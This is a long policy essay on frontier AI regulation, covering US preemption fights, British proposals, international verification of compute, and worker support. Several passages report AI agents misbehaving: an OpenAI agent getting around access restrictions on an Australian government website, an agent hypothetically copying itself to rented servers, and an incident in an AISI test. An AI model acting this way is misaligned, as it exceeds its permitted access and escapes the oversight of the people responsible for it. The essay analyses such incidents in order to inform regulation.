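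If the Under Secretary used the power over frameworks to impose a 60-day waiting period before any new model could do research, a court would probably strike it down. The Act only requires a framework to explain how a developer decides whether to use a model internally. A rule requiring the framework to name the person who makes that decision would be much more likely to survive a challenge. If Congress wants officials to be able to impose a waiting period one day, the statute should explicitly grant that power. Companies could spend years fighting over vague wording in court, even though it might look more flexible.

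### Rules that wait for evidence

Congress could also pass a strict rule now that takes effect only if certain evidence appears. For example, a waiting period could begin once AI completes half of any developer's research with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, that share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, or five percentage points a month. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 50% in January 2027. A rule already passed could apply within days, while a Congress that started drafting in January might need until late 2028 to pass one.

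American courts have long accepted laws that take effect when the executive finds that a specified event has happened. Choosing the trigger is harder. If the rule starts automatically at 50%, everyone knows when it applies, but a developer at 48% has a good reason to change how it counts its research to stay below the threshold. If an official has to decide, the developer can't avoid the rule so easily, but the official may act for political reasons or refuse to act. A law could require the official to publish a decision, with reasons, within 30 days of an outside evaluator reporting that a company has crossed the threshold.

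Congress can't simply keep a veto over that decision. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house can't cancel an executive action on its own. Both houses must pass a measure, which the president can veto. The process is easier in the European Union, where the European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months.

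### Expiry dates, reviews and fast votes

An American law can get a similar result by making a power expire unless Congress renews it. The June draft would have ended both the limit on state laws and CAISI's authorities after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The FRONTIER Act sets no end date for its limit on state laws or for the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, though each order issued under those powers expires.

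An expiry date forces Congress to look at a law again, but it also gives an advantage to whoever wants the law to lapse. A company that dislikes a reporting duty only has to block its renewal, while companies that like a limit on state laws have to return to Congress and bargain to keep it. Expiry dates therefore suit limits on state laws and emergency powers better than they suit basic reporting duties.

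Useful laws can also expire for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats without breaking competition law, was due to expire in 2025. Roll Call reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal.

A compulsory review causes less uncertainty than an expiry date, but it may produce only a report. Requiring officials to either propose a change or explain in writing why none was needed would be more useful. A yearly review is also slow at the current pace, since training becomes about six times as efficient between reviews. Congress could require an extra review after any serious incident.

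Elected members could keep control by giving themselves a faster way to amend the statute. Congress has used a fast procedure for trade agreements, with a deadline for the vote, no changes to the bill and no need for 60 votes in the Senate. An AI law could let the Under Secretary propose an amendment, give committees 20 days to examine it and schedule a vote in each house within the next ten days. Members would have little time to understand the proposal and no chance to change it. Either house could also avoid the deadline by changing its own rules.

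Fast votes can weaken rules as well. Under the Congressional Review Act, simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature can cancel a recent agency rule. The agency can't then issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. If officials finished the framework rules late in 2028, the Congress that meets in January 2029 could cancel them this way.

### Committees, staff and practice

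Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint House-Senate committee, but on December 1 he lost the Senate Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

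A select committee usually investigates a subject and cannot send bills to the floor unless the House gives it that power. Without that power, a committee on AI could become just a ninth committee with an interest in the next package. If it had the power, one group of members could learn the subject and revise the law every year. They might also grow too close to the few companies they oversee, as has happened with committees that deal with a single industry. A joint committee could save witnesses from giving the same evidence twice, though each house would still have to pass the bill.

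Technical staff would help under any arrangement. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. A new team of 30 engineers and evaluators would cost $7.5 million a year if each cost $250,000, less than CAISI's small budget. Some of the team would need security clearances, because the most important incident reports may be secret.

More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to learn what happened in any incident. It can start at once, but it cannot force anyone to hand over documents, and its contacts at a company may be the people with the most to hide.

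Congress can act quickly in a crisis. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but many members had little time to read it. An exercise could help Congress prepare and reduce the risk of passing a bad law. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to send any emergency order to four committees within three days. Staff on those committees could practise with an invented order to find out who is cleared to read the secret parts and who can judge the test results. They could also draft short bills to extend or cancel such an order, and debate the wording before Congress needs them.

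AI could do some of the drafting and checking. The July text, for example, defines a frontier developer by referring to "subsection (l)" of a section that has no lettered subsections, and a model could find errors like that in minutes. But Congress might then be using a frontier developer's own model to write the rules for that developer. Congress could compare models from rival companies or run an open-weight model on its own computers, and it could keep staff responsible for the result.

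None of this would remove the main delay, because members would still have to agree to any compromise that AI drafted. The sponsors took seven weeks to turn the June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which has now been pending for more than four months.

### From a ten-year freeze to a federal floor

States can pass their own AI laws while Congress negotiates, unless Congress blocks them through preemption, in which national law overrides state law. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing almost all state laws that regulated AI, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

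The administration then sought a similar result without a statute. Trump's order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws are "onerous". The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, later proposed a statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replies that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

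An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Butler says, but federal pressure may still work. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's company. In Utah, a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but then the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" and the bill died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

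The Great American AI Act was more limited than the 2025 ban. It would have blocked only state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, and only for three years. Trahan's office described this as making the best state rules national standards. OpenAI proposed much the same in June under the name "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). But Axios reports in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) that 203 state legislators from 42 states, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, signed a letter against the freeze on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws.

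Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no end date, a change that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and apply general laws. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. However, a court might take "new" to mean only duties that states create after the Act, which would leave those three laws in force.

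If the sponsors' reading is right, the July text would block some state rules before their federal replacements take effect. Suppose Trump signed it on December 31, 2026. New York's frontier rules, due to start the next day, would never take effect. California could no longer make developers publish safety frameworks, and the federal requirement would not begin for another year. Companies might also have no government office to send most incident reports to for up to 180 days. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asks Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

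A court could make the gap permanent. If it struck down the federal disclosure duties, for example on free-speech grounds, section 9's limit on state laws might survive, because nothing in the July text makes the limit depend on those duties. Lawmakers could add a sentence ending the limit in any area where the federal duties are not in force.

Trahan's November 19 revision would solve much of this by making the federal rules a floor. State laws could protect people more than the federal rules do, but not less. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 72 hours, a state could require them within 24 hours but couldn't allow 15 days. The July text sets a ceiling in the three areas it covers, so states can't go beyond it there.

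It won't always be obvious whether a state or federal law protects people more. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only after someone has died, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers near misses. Comparing the laws one requirement at a time would let the state keep its 24-hour deadline for deaths, while the federal rule covered everything else. If a federal official made the comparison, a hostile administration could declare every state law weaker. It would be better for a court to decide, with the state law staying in force until the court ruled.

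### One rulebook or many

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one national standard. His example is online safety laws that require a company to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. A large company can hire lawyers to resolve the conflict, but a small one may have to leave the state.

CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. More than 93% of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption. If the effect were half as large, the total would fall to about $320 billion.

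The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about frontier safety laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone, but only three states have frontier laws, and all three use the same compute threshold. If ten states each required a separate annual audit costing $2 million, the bill would be $20 million a year for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years. Duplicate reports are a better reason to complain, because they waste safety staff's time and put secrets in more places. A federal law could fix that by having developers file one report that every state accepts.

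States have acted faster than Congress, which has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. This makes fifty different sets of extreme rules seem less likely, but it also makes it less likely that states will quickly fill every gap. State laws can also be slow to take effect, as the 2028 start date in Illinois shows.

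The White House's argument for preempting state laws is stronger for the development of AI than for its use. It calls development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. If California made every developer there wait a year between models, it would slow AI for the whole country, including people who can't vote in California. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

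That argument is much weaker for reporting. When New York requires an incident report sooner, a company does some extra work and the rest of the country loses little. Yet section 9, read literally, blocks states from requiring more reports and doesn't mention waiting periods or bans. A court might find that a state ban conflicts with the federal system anyway, but Congress should make that explicit. It would make more sense to let states go further on reporting and audits, and to reserve for Congress any rule that slows or stops development nationwide. Some states may want that power if Congress fails to act, so the reservation should have an expiry date.

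## What one country can do when AI is built elsewhere

Most national parliaments have no authority over frontier developers, unlike Congress and the California legislature, which can argue over which of them should regulate the companies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction.

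A country that hosts a frontier developer can inspect the developer's offices, question its staff and stop a training run. A country that only uses the products can still decide what companies may sell there, what its government buys and how data centres within its borders operate. Britain is in between, because Google DeepMind is based in London but its American parent could move the work to California.

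### Tools for countries that only use the products

The most direct tool is a condition on sales. Britain could let a developer sell its chatbot only if it reports serious incidents involving any of its models, including ones it never releases. This rule would have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Whether a developer accepts a country's demand depends on how the cost compares with the profit it makes there. For example, a developer that makes £300 million a year in profit from one country would accept an audit costing £20 million, but it would leave if the country tried to impose a worldwide delay costing £2 billion. This makes it much easier for a single country to get information from a developer than to restrain it.

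Countries can ask for more if they act together. If a thorough safety assessment costs £500 million a year, a country worth £300 million a year to the developer can't insist on it alone, but two such countries can if they accept the same assessment. If each wants its own version, the cost doubles and the developer may leave both.

A government can usually set conditions on the AI it buys without passing a new law. A health service could refuse to buy a model unless the developer shares independent test results and promises to report incidents within 72 hours. These terms should be in the first contract, because a hospital that already depends on a model has little bargaining power.

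A government has physical control over some of the computers that run AI if the data centres are in its country. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply cyber security rules to data centres and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding an emergency power to shut down a malfunctioning model. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) reports the government's reply that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model there would not stop others from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Britain could not turn off a model running in California, but if an agent copied itself to rented servers in Slough, a British power to disconnect those servers would be useful.

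Testing expertise gives Britain influence that most countries lack. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament how quickly the AI Security Institute had seen frontier models improve at cyber work. Since late 2024, the tasks they could be relied on to finish had become twice as long every five months, and most recent models were well ahead of that trend. Britain also chairs an international network on measuring advanced AI, whose members include the United States, the EU and France, according to a written exchange between Goldsmith and Wood (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. A small country could use such test results without building its own institute.

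Testers can cause incidents too. Over the summer AISI reported an incident in one of its own tests, in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results.

### Australia's Medicare breach

According to the British AI minister, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government website in June 2026 (LBC, *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*). The Australian government said it knew of no access to personal medical records and had no evidence of a wider breach.

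*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that Australia did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". As the headline suggests, the government was considering tougher rules by November.

A country in Australia's position could require any company that sells AI there to report within 72 hours of learning that one of its agents has entered a local computer system without permission. The law should also make companies check their agents' records for such break-ins. Complying would cost a large developer little, so even a country with a medium-sized market could impose these rules. Better security on government websites would also help, but Narayan told Parliament that the organisations affected by the incidents reported over the summer had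 all met their countries' cyber security standards.

### The British committee's plan

The Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (HC 689) on November 18, 2026. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The right-hand column of this table gives a rough judgement of how far a British statute could fill each gap without help from abroad.

| Gap | What Britain could do alone |
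|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | Set them in law |
| Legal access to models | Require it for models sold or built in Britain |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Make them a condition of sale |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Impose them only on work done in Britain |
| Safety evidence before release | Require it before release in Britain |
| Incident reporting | Require it from any company that sells there |
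| Power to stop a model | Stop sales and British servers, but not development abroad |
| Safeguards for irreversible releases | Very little if the developer publishes the model abroad |
| Liability and redress | Change the law, though collecting damages abroad may be hard |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect staff who work in Britain |

Britain could do something about most of these, but it has least control over training and internal use, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

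The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to SCL, the regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, block a release, or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply technical evidence. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

LabourList's opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposed making AISI the regulator instead, because of its technical expertise. The committee's design is probably better, because companies currently show AISI their models voluntarily and may share less with a body that can punish them. But AISI and a separate regulator would compete for the same few experts. The power to pause training would also be weak against a company working in Texas,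 since the regulator could only threaten its British sales.

### Why the government has held back

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers have since given several reasons for caution.

In January 2026, a minister rejected a call in the House of Lords for an international moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

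Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on December 6 that no country can solve the problem with a law of its own, because frontier development happens in the United States and, after a time lag, in China. He also feared that Britain could lose access to developers' models if it forced them to accept independent testing. He said that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having all the companies and no regulation, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

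Reynolds is right about a ban, which would stop some work in London and very little elsewhere. His point about access is much weaker against duties that developers already have elsewhere than against a demand that no other country makes. From January, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and a company would hardly leave Britain because it had to send a copy there. The signatories of the September accord with President Trump have also promised to hire outside auditors. Britain could ask for those auditors' findings before it imposes tests of its own.

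The January argument is less convincing, because using AI widely doesn't prevent an accident at an American company. It may still make Britain richer and improve its cyber defences.

### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. He wants G20 leaders to approve it at their summit on November 27–28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. It would have four principles:

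- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene;
- developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The second and third could become law almost as they stand. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside AI companies (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The first is harder to turn into law. AISI wrote to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). None of the four limits the speed of self-improvement, although Burnham gave self-improvement as his reason for acting now.

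The summit is also a year away. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown about fivefold by then. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long. AISI plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and governments could write those standards into their purchasing contracts immediately. The committee wants ministers to publish negotiating objectives within three months of its report, including an assessment of options for a treaty. It also insists that the talks not delay safeguards at home.

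The United States may be the main obstacle. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so Burnham may have to choose between a vague text that everyone signs and a stronger one that fewer countries sign. The smaller group could achieve more if all its members required companies to meet the same duties before selling AI in their markets.

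### Do national limits only help China?

This argument applies mainly to American limits. Britain has no lead over China to lose, and a British duty to report incidents would barely slow anyone's research. For the United States, whether it holds depends on how far ahead American developers are and how long a limit would delay them.

Estimates of the lead vary. Narayanan and Kapoor think openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and Hot Air cites a Chinese model that nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on one index. But these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies use internally, so they may understate the lead in automated research.

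If the American lead is six months and both countries are advancing equally fast, one 60-day wait reduces it to four months, and three use it up. But if a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers to 80% of the American pace, the lead grows by about 2.4 months a year, which more than covers one such wait. Reporting duties and whistleblower protection use up almost none of the lead. The China argument therefore justifies caution about repeated waits, but it is a poor reason to reject the rest of the bills in Congress.

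Chip exports could matter at least as much as a waiting period. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But the administration was willing to let a rival buy that many chips, so it can't easily argue that a 60-day wait would give that rival too much of an advantage.

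The controls are getting tighter. On November 16, the department issued a rule to address a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, including Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties, including Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, support adding further restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

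Chip controls may slow the development of the next Chinese model, but they don't affect models Chinese developers have already published. The Commons committee expects cheap open-weight models to spread quickly, and they could become part of the British economy without any contract between the developer and its users. A government would then have no seller to bargain with, but it could still test the models and publish the results, keep unsafe ones out of public services, and hold businesses responsible for how they use them.

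Chinese officials have criticised the American debate about pacing, but they have not rejected human control of AI. After Amodei's September essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". President Xi Jinping has said that AI will "always remain under human control", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Xi's wording is close to Burnham's, so a shared statement of principle looks possible, but a limit on research would be much harder to agree on. Amodei wants China to accept limits while the United States keeps its chip controls, so Beijing has a reason to see pacing as a way to keep China behind.

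### Checking that other countries comply

Neither government is likely to slow its developers for long unless it can check that the other is doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this checking into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a country's chips really did the work it declared and that this work followed the rules. They must also confirm that the country is not doing undeclared work in either known or hidden data centres.

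Suppose a treaty bans new models from doing AI research for 60 days. A developer declares that a data centre with 50,000 chips spent the whole period serving customers. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work to see whether they get the same results, then use power readings to estimate the total amount of computing. If the declared work needed only 40,000 chips, the developer has to explain what the other 10,000 were doing. But if the estimate is accurate only to within 10%, the developer could use as many as 5,000 chips for secret research without inspectors noticing.

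Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. A country would be safer using several, because they have different weaknesses.

| Method | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they ran | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips |
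| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical readings with the declared work | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for hidden projects | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

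The methods ready now depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks loyal staff and punishes those who talk. The technical methods would be harder to fool once they work, but for now a determined state could probably get around them.

These verification methods are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller ones could escape notice. Those smaller projects could also achieve more as training becomes more efficient. Even perfect verification shows only that a country followed a rule, not that the rule reduces the danger.

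Inspecting chips also creates risks. A device that can read what a chip is processing might leak a company's models, and one that can also switch chips off would give whoever controls it a lot of power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Legislatures can start on much of this before there is a treaty. They can fund research on the devices and pay teams to try to defeat them. Congress could have NIST run the testing as a contest, and Parliament could fund an AISI trial in a British data centre. Both legislatures could protect employees who report hidden computing projects, and authorise inspectors to share limited findings with foreign governments. In the private sector, Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

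Verification could also give China a reason to cooperate. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could check how exported chips were used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. American negotiators could then offer China more chips in return for inspections. A permanent ban like the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act would rule out that offer unless Congress made an exception for chips subject to inspection.

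## Preparing workers, public finances and checks on government power

A country that can't control how companies build AI can still decide how its benefit offices, tax system and courts respond to the effects. Some of that work has to start early. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so they would come too late if governments began only after extremely advanced AI had arrived.

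When the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work in March 2020, many states' unemployment computers were too old to calculate benefits that would replace a set share of each person's wages. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to benefits, which gave many low-paid workers more than they had earned in their jobs.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

Researchers have reached different answers about AI's effect on employment, partly because they studied different workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or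 grew.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had almost no effect on average earnings or hours in Denmark. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, but the estimates ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale examined how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared, and it also found no clear disruption.

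These findings can all be true, because a study of people who already have jobs will mostly miss graduates whom nobody hired. The fall among young Americans may also have other causes, such as the rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' cutbacks after heavy hiring in the pandemic. All three studies use data from before the AI agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the next few years.

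Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, want to improve workforce data through their Workforce Transparency Act, which would let companies voluntarily share anonymised figures (Office of Senator Budd press release, 2026). However, a company that is replacing most of its staff has little reason to share its figures.

### Four kinds of support

Amodei thinks there is a decent chance that AI will cause lasting job loss, and he proposes several forms of help. Which ones make sense depends on how long people stay out of work.

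| Tool | How it works | What it assumes | Could it start automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Pays part of the gap when someone takes a lower-paid job | Other jobs exist, and pay recovers within a few years | Yes, for an occupation or region |
| Retention credit | Cuts taxes for employers that keep their staff | The slump is short, or staff need time to retrain | Yes, with a fixed end date |
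| Capital account | Gives each person a share in investments | Income moves permanently from workers to owners | Not usefully, because accounts need years to grow |
| Income support | Pays people whether or not they find work | Many people can't find work for years | Yes, after a longer test |

If a translator who earned $70,000 takes a job at $50,000, wage insurance that covers half the gap pays $10,000 a year. This gives the translator a reason to start a new career early instead of waiting for the old one to return. If AI takes over the new job too, the insurance will only have delayed the loss.

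Retention credits can waste a lot of money on jobs that were safe. If an employer gets $5,000 for each of 100 workers but would have kept 90 of them anyway, the government spends $500,000 to save ten jobs, or $50,000 each. That may be worthwhile if it gives each worker a year to retrain, but not if it only delays a permanent job loss.

Capital accounts grow slowly, so they need to start early. If the government pays in $1,000 a year and investments earn 5%, each person has about $5,500 after five years and $33,000 after 20. Withdrawing 4% a year from the larger sum would provide only about $1,300 annually. Income support works immediately but costs far more. Paying $25,000 a year to five million people would cost $125 billion annually, which Amodei would raise through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

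The government would need that money just as its usual revenue was shrinking. An American worker earning $80,000 generates roughly $21,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes. If AI does the same work for $20,000, the employer's profit rises by about $66,000, including the payroll tax it no longer pays, and the 21% corporate tax on that profit brings in about $14,000. The Treasury is about $7,000 worse off before it pays the worker any benefits, though it may recover part of this by taxing shareholders and the AI supplier. Faster economic growth could more than make up the difference, but Congress would still have to tax profits effectively.

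### A trigger with numbers

Since 1970, American law has automatically extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate crosses set levels. A similar law for AI could start wage insurance for an occupation when its employment is at least 5% below the 2026 average and has fallen at least three percentage points more than overall employment. If both conditions still hold two years later, displaced workers would qualify for longer income support.

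Suppose two million people worked in customer service in 2026.

| | Spring 2028 | Summer 2028 | Summer 2029 | Summer 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service jobs | 1,940,000 | 1,880,000 | 1,760,000 | 1,760,000 |
| Change since 2026 | −3% | −6% | −12% | −12% |
| Change in all jobs since 2026 | 0% | −1% | −1% | −1% |
| Result | Nothing | Wage insurance starts | Wage insurance continues | Income support starts |

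If 60,000 of the people affected by summer 2028 take jobs that pay $12,000 less, covering half the gap costs $360 million a year.

The fixed 2026 baseline is important because a rule that compared each year with the one before would show no change in summer 2030 and stop the support, although 240,000 jobs would still be missing. Congress would have to update the baseline occasionally, because some occupations shrink for ordinary reasons.

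The rule applies whether or not AI caused the fall, since few workers could prove the cause. It also needs a separate measure of hiring among people under 25, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. A single company could not manipulate these figures as easily as it could a trigger based on its own research. But most states' wage records don't include workers' occupations, so officials couldn't run this trigger well today.

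### Warner's fund and a commission

Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would pay states to add job titles and hours to those records. It would also fund training, pilot projects that could include wage insurance, and grants to employers that retain or redeploy staff. Employers would have to agree on targets, consult their workers and return the money if they broke the agreement. Officials would use indicators such as benefit claims and entry-level hiring to decide which workers get priority, and nobody would have to prove that AI was the main cause of a job loss.

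The money would come from limiting "bonus depreciation" for AI data centres, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). This tax break lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. On $10 billion of equipment, the deduction saves $2.1 billion in tax. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the Treasury would collect $1.68 billion more in the first year but $420 million less in each of the next four. Most of the gain therefore comes from collecting tax earlier, and the extra revenue would disappear if companies stopped building, perhaps just as more workers needed help.

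The fund would also depend on Congress approving the spending. Between four and five years after the bill became law, the Labor Secretary would report on whether to extend the programme and whether labour indicators should decide that. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, reports that the fund would end after five years. If so, the Secretary's report could arrive as late as the day the fund expires.

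The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, from Warner and the Republican senator Mike Rounds, would create a commission with ten voting members and a budget of $5.25 million. After seven months, it would publish estimates of how AI will change employment in each industry over five and ten years, and state its confidence in them. After 13 months, it would recommend laws on retraining, unemployment insurance and tax. Jay Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced a House version in April (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers*, 2026).

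A commission suits the tax questions because both parties will have to compromise on them. But if the bill became law in March 2027, the commission would deliver its recommendations in April 2028, and Congress would have to pass them during an election year. States can start replacing the computer systems that pay benefits without waiting for a commission, because they would probably need better ones to pay wage insurance or income support.

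### When nobody is left to refuse

AI could also replace some of the people who limit what a government can do. Presidents and generals depend on others to carry out their orders. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and officials have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of a president's legal protections, so they have good reason to refuse an illegal order. An AI system built to obey would not refuse out of conscience or fear of prison.

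Suppose an illegal surveillance programme needs 2,000 analysts, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does the analysis and only ten people run the programme, that chance rises to 95%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the first figure is too low, but the programme is still much more likely to stay secret with ten people than with 2,000.

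Officials can abuse their power too, and an AI system trained to refuse illegal orders might refuse them more reliably than a frightened employee. But a single AI system might eventually do the work of a whole department, so it could do more harm than one official could.

**Approval by the legislature.** LawAI proposes that Congress list high-risk uses of AI, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military operations. Using an AI system for any of these would be illegal until Congress passed a law allowing that system. The president would have to describe the system, its test results, who may use it and which later changes would not need a new vote. Narrow AI tools and prototypes would be exempt.

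Without a vote the system stays off, so gridlock would protect the public, but it would also block useful systems. Developers also replace models so often that an approval could soon be out of date. Enforcement could be weak too, because the prosecutors who would punish an illegal deployment work for the president. Congress could let people harmed by an illegally deployed system sue. LawAI also wants Congress to have its own AI research office, with separate staff for each party and some shared experts, so that members don't have to rely on the executive's tests.

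**Disclosure of instructions.** Chan and colleagues suggest publishing the specifications that describe how government AI systems should behave. Agencies should also disclose the standing instructions they add. If a tax agency told its system to scrutinise donors to one party more closely, a court could see that instruction. Police could show sensitive instructions to a judge or a committee with security clearance instead of the public. Inspectors would still need to test the system itself, because training can produce behaviour that isn't in any written instruction.

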